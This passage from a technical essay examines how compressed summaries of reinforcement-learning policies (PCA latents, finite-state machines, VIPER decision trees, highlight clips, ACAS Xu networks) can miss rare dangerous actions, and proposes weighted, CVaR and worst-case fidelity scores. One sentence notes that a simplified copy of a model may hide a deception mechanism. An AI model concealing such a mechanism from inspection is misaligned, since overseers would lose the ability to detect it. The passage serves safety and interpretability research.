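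Tenedini and colleagues also compressed weights, but they trained their autoencoder to match the policies' actions. They generated tens of thousands of policies with no task in mind and kept the ones whose actions differed most from their 15 nearest neighbours' actions. Their loss has the same form as E, with policies in place of checkpoints. For Mountain Car, they took about 3,000 probe states from an even grid over position and velocity. For three simulated robots (an arm, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah"), they drew a similar number at random from the range of possible states.

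To test the latent space, they decoded many points in it and ran the resulting policies on several tasks. They report performance recovery, on which 0 is the worst return in the original set of policies and 1 is the best. These are the results for Mountain Car with 1,185-parameter networks and 50,000 generated policies:

| Task | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the right-hand hilltop | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
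| Move fast | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Stay high on the slopes | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Two latent variables are enough to recover the best hill-climbing policies. Policies that stay high on the slopes are recovered much less well, which Tenedini and colleagues attribute to how few of them the training set contained. Recovery is measured against the best policies in that set, so the set contained better ones than those decoded. The search may account for part of the shortfall, because its grid limits came from the interquartile range of the training codes, and unusual policies may lie outside the grid. However, a later reinforcement learning search of the latent space also failed at this task.

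The "height" policies were rare among the policies, whereas an action that is dangerous in only one state is rare among the states. Getting that action wrong would have little effect on the loss, because the loss averages the squared error over all states. In Mountain Car, the action is an acceleration between −1 and 1. Suppose the original policy accelerates fully to the left in one of the 3,000 grid states and the decoded copy accelerates fully to the right. The squared error in that state is 4, which adds 4 / 3,000, or about 0.0013, to the average. An error of 0.037 in every state, which is too small to notice, would add about as much.

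Selecting unusual policies would not help here, because the measure of difference also adds up squared errors over the grid. Two policies that take opposite actions in one state are a distance of 2 apart, while two that differ by 0.1 in every state are 5.5 apart. Tenedini and colleagues designed the method to speed up learning, and searching the latent space converged faster than every standard algorithm they tried in seven of eight tasks. A developer who used the same latent variables to check for dangerous actions would need them to preserve rare actions, which the loss does not measure.

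### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

The best-known experiments on what is lost when a network is simplified date from 2024 and used small networks that process text or classify inputs. Researchers simplified these networks with the same tools used on agents' policies, though none of the networks is itself a policy.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict which kind of closing bracket comes next in a string of nested brackets. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. For this task, the second layer has to select the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which it does by comparing vectors called keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors either by projecting them onto a few directions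 using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, or by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster.

On bracket patterns from training, four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and lost the finer distinctions that the new patterns required.

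A similar gap appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to complete Java code. They reduced one component, which seems to copy earlier words, from 64 dimensions to 16. For words that had already appeared in the code, agreement with the original network fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in programming languages absent from training. Predictions of spaces and keywords suffered less, and more deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap.

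Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It forced the second layer to select exactly one earlier bracket, while the original model selects several to varying degrees. On strings nested deeper than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often. Someone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how often the original fails, much as someone who read only summary A would miss the robot's collisions.

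Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The data used for the simplification may not have contained the relevant cases, or the network may represent some important features only weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested the second possibility in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to give two separate answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. After the network had learned both perfectly, they kept only the top principal components of its last hidden layer. With two components, the easy answer was still perfect, but the hard one was no better than chance. The hard answer needed at least four components.

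The two answers were equally important to the network's task, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one around 5%. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Part of that gap comes from how variance is calculated. Even if both features shift the layer's outputs equally far, the variance each explains is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples containing the feature. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one.

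The 2025 article draws on the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication. It does cite concurrent work by Fel and colleagues, who found similar biases in larger networks trained on more natural data. One exception is a kind of image network in the 2024 experiments that represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn.

A summary can keep a feature that explains little of the variance, provided few other features explain more. *Patterning* (2026) applied PCA to small language models and looked at the component that tracks the induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In two of the models this component explained only 2.88% and 2.16% of the variance, but it ranked second, so a two-dimensional summary would have kept it.

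The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the wider difficulty the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search a simplified copy of a model for a mechanism that produces deception and find none, the original may still have one.

### Finite-state machines and the missing button press

Direct evidence from agents comes from a different kind of summary, the finite-state machine. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) made these machines from policies with a memory, which a recurrent neural network stores as a list of numbers and updates at every step. Each machine has a limited number of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each observation.

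They ran the agent and recorded its memory and observations. They then trained autoencoders whose middle layer could only take the values −1, 0 and 1, and inserted these into the network so that every memory and observation passed through a discrete code. Each memory code became a state of the machine, and each observation code became one of its observations. A standard algorithm then merged equivalent states. For Pong, three memory states were enough for a perfect score of 21.

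In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the original agent scored 773 and the best machine 423. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press "fire" to continue. The machine never did, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. The press takes up a tiny share of an episode, so the autoencoders could reach a low average error without preserving it, but losing it reduced the score by nearly half. Anyone who ran the machine could see this problem in its return, but a missed dangerous action may not show up there.

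The merging step can also hide the reason for an action. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that minimised machines for Pong and Bowling put scenes that look quite different to a person into the same state. The algorithm merges states that lead to the same actions, whatever the states mean. In a machine for the hospital robot, a single "stop" state might cover a person ahead, a closed lift door and the end of a shift. The machine's predictions could all be correct, but an engineer could not tell from it which stops protect someone.

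Minimisation can also change what the policy does. For LunarLander, Danesh and colleagues reduced one machine from 1,389 states to 19, and its score fell from 204.9 to 147. This is probably because the table contains only transitions that occurred in the recorded episodes. The algorithm can fill the blank entries in whatever way gives the smallest machine, and entries for rare situations are the most likely to be blank.

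Danesh and colleagues prefer to start from the unminimised machine and shorten only the stretches in which no decision occurs, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. They then use functional pruning to find out which decisions matter. At each decision point they remove branches one at a time, starting with the least visited, and send the agent down the most frequent branch instead. If average performance stays within a set tolerance, they make the removal permanent. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision with no loss of score. This helps show that an agent does not need to react to the screen, but it would be a risky way to simplify the hospital robot. A branch that stops the robot for a person on the floor would be among the first considered for removal, and its effect on the average could easily fall within the tolerance.

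### Possible remedies

Adding a second component would capture the person on the floor in the robot example, but real checkpoints differ in many more ways. Any habit that affects two probe states and half of the checkpoints has a variance of 0.5. With fifty such habits, the dangerous one would rank fifty-first at best, and PCA could not distinguish it from harmless quirks that also affect a single state. The developers could reproduce all 200 checkpoints exactly with 199 components, but that would be too many to serve as a summary.

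Tenedini and colleagues' results suggest that extra dimensions help with some behaviours more than others. For the cheetah's front flips, recovery rose from 0.54 with five dimensions to 0.74 with eight and 1.20 with sixteen. For staying high in Mountain Car, recovery rose only from 0.45 with two dimensions to 0.47 with three.

Developers can also choose probe states that show specific hazards. Suppose they replace 400 of the 10,000 random states with scenes of people on the floor, at different distances and in different corridors. If 10 of the 200 checkpoints drive on in all of these scenes, the habit now has a variance of 400 × 0.0475 = 19, and PCA with two components will keep it. If a checkpoint stops in some scenes and drives on in others, the variance spreads over several directions and adding the scenes helps less. The average error also no longer reflects the robot's normal rounds,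 so the developers should report fidelity on the random states separately.

Varied data alone may not be enough. Koul and colleagues trained their autoencoders on episodes in which, after a random point, the agent took a random action 30% of the time, and the Breakout machine still lost the button press. The probes have to include the particular hazard, so someone has to think of it first. Friedman and colleagues likewise expect that fitting a simplification to unfamiliar data would close the gap in some cases, but not where the network represents the relevant feature weakly.

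A third option is to keep dangerous behaviour out of the compression. The developers could describe each checkpoint by its ten latent variables plus the share of hazard scenes in which it acts dangerously. A checkpoint that drives on in 12 of 400 scenes would get a value of 3%, however little those scenes contribute to the variance. Plotting this number over training would show when the habit appeared. I think this is the most promising of the three options, because it records the dangerous habit even if the crossings take up all ten latent variables.

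To be useful, the extra number has to be reported separately for each type of hazard. If it covers every hazard at once, a checkpoint that hits people on the floor can get the same 3% as one that drives down the stairs. To predict individual actions, the developers would also have to store the scenes in which the failures occurred. Finding no failures in 400 scenes doesn't rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000, so estimating such rare failures takes other methods.

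## Weighting disagreements by cost and scoring the worst fraction

Engineers who know which of their recorded states are hazard states can keep counting matching actions and let those states count for more. Weighted fidelity is

F_w = Σ w(sᵢ) · 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)] / Σ w(sᵢ)

where w(sᵢ) is the weight of test state sᵢ and both sums run over all N test states. With equal weights, it is the ordinary average fidelity.

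### The two summaries with weights

Summary A predicts "stop" in all 50 states in which the network drives at a person on the floor. Summary B is wrong only in 30,000 harmless states. If the engineers give each of the 100 hazard states a weight of 10,000 and each of the other 999,900 states a weight of 1, the weights total 1,999,900. A's errors have a combined weight of 500,000, so its score falls from 99.995% to about 75%. B's errors have a combined weight of 30,000, so it scores about 98.5%.

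B now scores higher, but only because the weight is large enough. If each hazard state has weight w, A loses 50w and B loses 30,000, so B scores higher only when w is above 600. Engineers who thought a wrong prediction about a person was 500 times as bad as one about a pillar would still choose A.

### The gap between the best and worst action

The usual way to avoid picking weights by hand is to compute them from the agent's Q-values:

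w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in s. At the top of the stairs, the best action keeps the robot upright and the worst sends it down, so this Q-gap is large. In an empty corridor, all four actions lead to nearly the same return, so the gap is small.

The choice follows from the performance-difference identity. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a wrong action by the summary loses at most the gap in that state. The sum of the gaps over all the states where the summary errs is therefore an upper limit on the return it loses, provided the states come from the summary's own episodes.

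The limit can be far too high, because a single absurd action is enough to produce a large gap. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall even though nothing seems to be at stake. It suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on what the agent currently does.

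*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) instead looks for states where acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally. If one of the robot's four actions is disastrous and the other three are equally good, the difference between the best and the average Q-value is a quarter of the Q-gap, the difference between the best and the worst. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines "true criticality" as the return an agent would lose, on average, if random actions replaced its own for n steps. The Q-gap is only a proxy for this loss, since it does not directly measure how much damage a given number of mistakes would do. But measuring true criticality takes many simulated runs from each state, while computing the Q-gap takes one subtraction.

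### How VIPER fits a tree

Most methods for fitting a tree minimise the plain number of mismatches. Farooq and Iqbal still fitted their drone trees this way in 2026, although they built them for safety verification. VIPER, the method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, uses the Q-gap to decide which states the tree must get right. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
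2. Label every recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its Q-gap.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

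The first two steps come from an earlier method called DAGGER and deal with the drift that occurs when a tree takes control. The third step accounts for how bad a wrong action would be in each state. CART counts every row of its data equally, so a state that appears more often has more influence on the tree. If the gap is 5,000 at the top of the stairs and 0.01 in an empty corridor, two recorded stair states will together appear in the new training set about as often as a million corridor states.

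Including the gap in the loss let Bastani and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the lost return. DAGGER's bound, u · H · ε, treats every error as the worst possible one. Suppose the tree errs in 3% of 1,000 steps, always in states with a gap of 0.01, while a fall down the stairs would reduce the return by 5,000. The main term of DAGGER's bound is then 5,000 × 1,000 × 0.03, or 150,000, even though the tree never errs near the stairs. With the gap in the loss, that term is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.01, or 0.3. The proof needs a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so the bound motivates VIPER but is not guaranteed to hold for it.

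In Pong, Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAGGER, which counted all errors equally. Both described the game by seven measurements, such as the position and velocity of the ball, instead of pixels. The table lists the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

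They think VIPER's trees are smaller because it prioritises accuracy in critical states. Some tasks still need large trees. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart, but a tree for the running "cheetah" robot needed 9,757 nodes to earn 4,014 points, while the network earned 4,189. Saulières describes later methods that build on VIPER, including MAVIPER, which produces coordinated trees for teams of agents, and MoËT, which outperformed VIPER in both fidelity and reward.

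### Pricing the action the tree actually chooses

VIPER gives all wrong actions in a state the same penalty. If the network stops at the top of the stairs, VIPER penalizes a tree that turns left, away from the edge, as much as one that drives forward. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) make the penalty depend on which action the tree chooses. Their method, Dpic, builds the tree to maximize total advantage. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the agent's policy.

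Weighting mismatches by advantage alone worked poorly for very small trees. On the cart-pole task, where 200 is a perfect score, a Dpic tree with at most three nodes averaged 17.8, while a tree fitted by plain imitation averaged 175.7. With up to 31 nodes, Dpic did better, averaging 199.2 against 190.0. Li and colleagues explain that a small tree differs so much from the network that it soon reaches states the data don't cover. Adding a fixed penalty for every mismatch, on top of the advantage, brought the three-node tree back to 175.7. One of the Dpic variants had the highest return in 15 of 18 comparisons on three simple tasks, though trying five penalty strengths and keeping the best helped somewhat.

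Their results also show how much VIPER depends on its first step. They tested a version that resamples by Q-gap but uses only episodes played by the network. Plain imitation earned a higher return than this version in 13 of the same 18 combinations of task and tree size, and tied in two. In Pong, the reduced version had equivalent fidelity but scored −7.6 instead of 21.0. Weighting by Q-gap alone therefore did little good when the tree was going to take control.

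### Checking the finished trees

A tree is easier to verify than a network because it consists of simple threshold tests. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that VIPER's 31-node tree, which played a simplified Pong game perfectly, could never lose. They set out to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same guarantee would then apply from each new position, so the ball would keep returning indefinitely.

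Within each region of the state space, the ball's movement and the tree's response follow linear formulas. Bastani and colleagues wrote these as logical constraints and gave them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. They used it to search for a starting position from which the ball would fail to return, and it found the failure near the edge of the screen.

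They then found two repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in a region where the tree was taking a clearly bad one. The other was to make the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that the tree never loses with either repair, and every check took about five seconds.

The other checks were more limited. For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree was stable, meaning that it would bring the pole back to rest. The tree had a perfect return of 200, but neither it nor the network was stable, because the reward only required that the pole not fall too far. They could prove stability only after fitting a new tree to a different controller designed for it.

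Researchers could also measure how far a state must change before the tree changes its action. For the Pong tree, this took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

All these proofs apply only to the tree. If the network still controls the robot, a proof that the tree never drives at anyone is no evidence that the network won't.

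### Showing people the states that matter

Q-gaps can also determine which clips a human reviewer sees. The *HIGHLIGHTS* method (Amir and Amir, 2018) runs an agent and saves short clips around the states with the largest gaps. In the paper's experiments, it kept five 40-step clips from 50 games of Pac-Man. For the hospital robot, all five clips might show the same staircase. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already saved and keeps whichever has the larger gap, so the summary can include other kinds of scene.

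Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time and asked people which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 participants, the odds compared with random clips were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with its more varied version.

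Two agents can behave identically in their most important states and differently elsewhere, and then their highlights look the same. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore search for disagreements. One agent plays while the program asks the other what it would do in each state. Where the answers differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps in a copy of the game, and then returns to following the first. The importance of the disagreement is

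Im = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|

where s₁ and s₂ are the states the two agents have reached by the end of those steps, and V adds both agents' valuations after putting them on a common scale. The two then swap roles, and viewers see the most important disagreements side by side.

This could work well for comparing the robot's network with its tree. If the two steer the robot past a pillar on different sides, it ends up in almost the same place a few steps later, so the disagreement gets a score near zero. At the stairs, one leaves the robot standing at the top and the other leaves it lying at the bottom, so the disagreement gets a high score. A tree has no valuations of its own, so the engineers would have to use the network's.

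Amitai and Amir tested the method on agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. In all three pairings of agents, the participants who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips (74 people took part). Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers marked down the best agent as indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which it hopped back and forth between logs. In a second study, Amitai and Amir asked 45 people about the driving habits of simulated cars. Seeing disagreements helped significantly in only one comparison, and mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

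The benefit of showing high-gap states varies with the task. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants what different agents were trying to achieve. HIGHLIGHTS worked better than clips of frequently visited states for the 159 people who judged Pac-Man agents, but not for the 127 who judged cars on a motorway. Bar charts that split each Q-value into its sources, such as points for pills and the penalty for dying, helped in both tasks.

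Selecting only one kind of moment can also mislead. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, showed clips of three Frogger agents and analysed answers from 77 people. They scored the gap between how well viewers thought each agent played and how well it actually did, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. Clips of favourable moments gave a fairly accurate picture of the best agent (0.27) but a very inaccurate one of an agent with badly tuned vision (0.95). With clips of adverse moments, the scores were 0.56 and 0.48.

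Viewers are poor judges of how much they have learned. Amir and Amir found that participants' confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy, and suspected that people do not notice what a short selection leaves out. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model described each agent's behaviour in text. Of 192 participants, 75.5% considered the text better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding the agent, but they were not significantly better at matching the text to the right agent than at matching the videos. All these studies tested whether people could compare, recognise or characterise agents, not whether they could find one rare dangerous action.

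### Scoring the worst fraction of cases

Another approach is to average only the worst cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of them. For a continuous range of losses, the formula is

CVaR_α = (1/α) · ∫ q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1

where q(u) is the loss that a share u of the cases does not exceed. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) credits the measure to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) and uses the mirror-image version for returns, where the worst cases are the lowest. With a finite list of N losses, one sorts them from largest to smallest and averages the first k:

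CVaR_α = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k) / k, where k is αN rounded up

CVaR, the average loss over the worst 1% of states, does not expose summary A's failures in the most dangerous states if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The worst 1% of a million states is 10,000 states. A has only 50 errors, so its CVaR is 50 / 10,000, or 0.005. B has 30,000 errors, enough to fill all 10,000 states, so its CVaR is 1, and it looks 200 times as bad as A.

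The result changes if a wrong prediction costs 10,000 in a hazard state and 1 elsewhere. A's total in the worst 1% is then 500,000, for a CVaR of 50, while B's is still 1. The table shows other fractions:

| Worst fraction | A, all errors cost 1 | B, all errors cost 1 | A, with hazard costs | B, with hazard costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (50 states) | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
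| 10% | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0.00005 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

When all errors have the same loss, A is at least as good as B at every fraction. An error about a pillar and an error about a person both get the maximum loss, so sorting by loss can't separate them. The loss has to reflect how harmful each error is before we score the worst fraction.

When disagreements are weighted by cost, B wins even on the full average, as the last row shows. Scoring only the worst fraction still helps because it makes the ranking less sensitive to the exact weights. On the full average, B wins only if an error in a hazard state is weighted more than 600 times as heavily as a harmless one. That threshold falls to 200 for the worst 1% and to 20 for the worst 0.1%. Engineers who can agree only that hitting a person is at least 50 times as bad as a detour could use the worst 0.1% and choose correctly.

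The same formula works for whole episodes, where the loss might be the number of collisions or how far the return falls below a target. Average returns can also hide a bad tail. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a network for cart-pole scored 500 with no variation, and the tree fitted to it averaged 488 with a spread of 59. The averages differ by only 2.4%, but unlike the network, the tree sometimes dropped the pole.

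Recent imitation methods account for rare bad outcomes during training. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* points out that a copy can match an expert's average return without matching its attitude to risk. For example, an expert might earn 100 in every episode, while the copy earns 101 in 99 episodes and 1 in the hundredth. Both average 100, but the copy earns only 1 in its worst 1% of episodes. One existing objective for risk-sensitive imitation adds the difference in CVaR, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the difference in average return. The paper instead proposes matching the expert's whole distribution of returns. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a CVaR safety constraint to the imitation loss. The extra term is zero when the learned policy satisfies the constraint, leaving only the imitation loss.

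*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (2026) makes the teacher network cautious instead. The teacher has extra information about its surroundings and learns to give more weight to bad outcomes, using CVaR or a similar measure. A student network that relies on vision then learns to imitate it. If the imitation step minimises an ordinary average error, the student could lose the teacher's caution in rare states, for the same reasons a summary does.

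### Recall on dangerous actions

The simplest score of this kind needs no weights, only a list of which actions are dangerous in which states. Recall is the share of the policy's dangerous actions that the summary predicts:

recall = dangerous actions predicted correctly / dangerous actions taken by the policy

Summary A predicts none of the network's 50 dangerous actions and Summary B predicts all 50, so their recall scores are 0% and 100%. The calculation excludes the 999,900 harmless states, so more time in the corridor cannot change either score.

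Recall counts only missed dangerous actions. A summary that predicted "forward" in all 100 hazard states would also have a recall of 100%, although the network stops in half of them. Engineers should therefore also report precision, the share of the summary's dangerous predictions that are correct. For this summary it is 50%.

If the tree will replace the network, recall is the wrong score, because a tree with high recall repeats the network's collisions. The engineers should instead count every dangerous action the tree takes, whether or not the network would have done the same.

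Recall gives every dangerous action the same weight, so a bumped ankle counts as much as a fall down the stairs. The engineers should therefore report recall separately for each type of hazard.

### When the agent does not recognise the danger

VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS take their weights from the agent's Q-values, which are least reliable where the agent is most dangerous. The hospital robot drives at people on the floor because it never learned to stop for them. If it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its Q-value for "forward" must be at least as high as for "stop" when someone is on the floor. The gap between its Q-values may be as small there as in an empty corridor.

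This can undo the benefit of weighting. Suppose the gap is 10,000 in the 50 hazard states where the robot correctly stops, and 1 everywhere else, including the 50 states with a person on the floor. The total weight is 1,499,950. A loses 50 of it and scores 99.997%, while B loses 30,000 and scores 98.0%, so A again ranks above B.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important. They suggest combining the judgments of several agents. This helps if the agents overlook different states, but agents trained in the same building with the same reward may well overlook some of the same ones.

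Even accurate Q-values reflect the reward, not the harm. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger agents had a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river and 200 for being hit by a car. With weights based on its Q-values, a mistake beside the water would count up to about 50 times as much as one in front of a car. In 2,000 test games, the agent never died in the river, but cars hit it 3,604 times.

Some networks have no Q-values because their training method adjusts the action probabilities directly. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability. If the robot goes forward with probability 0.97 and takes each of its other three actions with probability 0.01, the gap is the logarithm of 97, or about 4.6. This gap measures how much more likely the robot is to go forward than to take another action. With the same probabilities, it is 4.6 whether the path ahead is empty or a person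 is lying on it.

The scale of the weights also makes checkpoints harder to compare. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) notes that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy, so the gaps can be arbitrarily large. Weighted fidelity could therefore change between two checkpoints because the agent's Q-values changed, even if the summary predicts its actions equally well at both.

### Costs from outside the agent

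The natural reply is to take the weights from a source other than the robot. *Value Alignment Verification* uses the tester's values to find the states where the choice of action is critical, then checks whether the agent's action in those states is also best by those values. The weight of 10,000 for hazard states is external too. The hospital sets it, so it applies when a person is on the floor, whether or not the robot has learned to treat that state as important.

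People can also supply the judgment by marking examples. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) argues that criticality should account for the rest of the environment as well as the tested system's perspective, and proposes learning to recognise critical states from human observations. The hospital's staff could mark the moments in recorded rounds that alarmed them, and a model trained on those marks could assign weights to the other moments.

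A third source is a cost critic, a separate model that predicts future harm as Q-values predict future reward. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses one for walking robots. For each state, it predicts a range of possible safety costs, then averages the largest few with the CVaR formula. The paper uses this average to choose which situations the robot practises more. The average could also serve as a weight in a fidelity score, and it would stay high in states where the robot usually does well but occasionally falls.

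If an outside cost is used to weight a summary that predicts an agent, dangerous actions have to get more weight, not less. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns how risky each recorded action is and then trains a policy to imitate the recordings. In one version, the weight of each action is 1 minus its estimated risk, so an action with a risk of 0.95 has a weight of only 0.05. This suits a safer replacement for the agent, which should not copy dangerous behaviour. But a summary fitted this way would learn little from the moments when the robot drives at someone and would probably turn out like summary A.

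A cost critic can also miss dangers. If it learned from rounds in which nobody was on the floor, or in which nobody recorded that the robot had hit someone, it will assign a low cost to states with someone on the floor, just as the robot does. Predicting only the average cost is not enough either. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that limits on average cost can improve the worst outcomes indirectly but do not specify them. BCPPO uses disagreement between critics as a training signal, but the paper warns that the size of the disagreement is neither the probability that a state is unfamiliar nor a strict guarantee about tail risk.

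Like hazard probes, the costs people specify depend on which hazards they considered. The recorded state also has to contain enough information to distinguish a person on the floor from a bag. People will disagree about the costs, so engineers would do well to report weighted fidelity for several weights and the weight at which the ranking changes. Weighting can't account for a hazard state missing from the test data, because that state adds nothing to the sum.

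## Worst-case fidelity: finding or ruling out the most dangerous disagreement

A weighted score still depends on which states someone recorded. Worst-case fidelity is the largest disagreement between a summary and its policy over a stated set of states, whether or not anyone has recorded them:

W = max ℓ(s), over all states s in the set S

Here ℓ(s) is the loss in state s. The loss is zero when the summary and the policy choose the same action. A lower W is better, and a W of zero means the two agree everywhere in S.

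### Choosing the loss and the set of states

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. With this loss, W is almost always 1, because almost every real compression is wrong somewhere. Summary A, which misses all 50 of the hospital robot's dangerous actions, has a W of 1. Summary B, which is wrong only about harmless matters, also has a W of 1, as would a summary with a single error in a million states.

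The score is useful when the loss reflects harm. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 10,000 in a hazard state and 1 elsewhere, W is 10,000 for A and 1 for B. This is CVaR with the worst fraction reduced to a single state, and it depends even less on the exact weights, since B ranks above A as long as an error about a person has a larger loss than one about a pillar. The engineers can also set the loss to zero unless one of the two actions is dangerous, and report missed and added dangerous actions separately.

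The maximum ignores how often a state occurs, so the choice of S matters as much as the choice of loss. The robot's state includes its position and speed, and some combinations, such as full speed inside a closed lift, never occur. The network and the tree had no examples of these combinations, so their actions there are close to arbitrary, and a maximum over all combinations could easily come from one of them. S should therefore contain only states that can be reached from a permitted starting point. These are the states reachable under the network's control if the tree only predicts the network, or under the tree's control if the tree takes over.

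A search can only establish a lower bound on W. If it finds a disagreement with a loss of 10,000, then W is at least 10,000. If it finds nothing, W may still be that high. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every state in S. The proofs about VIPER's trees covered whole regions of states, but they were about each tree's behaviour, not its agreement with the network.

### A collision-avoidance table compressed 1,000-fold

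ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most popular test cases for such proofs. Its policy was originally a table. Once a second, the system looks up the current encounter in the table and gives the aircraft the advisory with the highest score. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. Seven numbers describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, and the previous advisory. The table scores each advisory at 120 million combinations of these numbers.

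The table takes up over 2 GB, too much for older certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with a neural network of 2.4 MB, about a thousandth of the size. They also tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of its states. The network chose a different advisory in 2.02% of the states, or about 2.4 million, so its W is 1 with the simplest loss.

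The network disagreed with the table more often in states where the table called for a turn. Julian and colleagues compared two ways of training it. With ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72 to 74% of these states. Increasing the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other raised this to between 90 and 94%. Even then, the error rate in these states was several times the overall rate of 2.02%.

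A single large network took 50 times as long to run as the table. Julian and colleagues therefore used 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. They tested the networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and counted near mid-air collisions. In the table below, a reversal is an encounter in which the system switches the direction of its turn.

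| Controller | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Original table, updated | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| 45 networks, smoother training data | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The final networks did slightly better than the table they replaced. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the networks' smooth interpolation between the table's entries, and show two encounters in which a network avoided a near-collision and the table did not. But controllers with similar totals can fail in different encounters. If the networks and the table were tested on the same encounters, the first version of the networks must have failed in at least 374 that the table survived. The final totals don't show how many such encounters remained.

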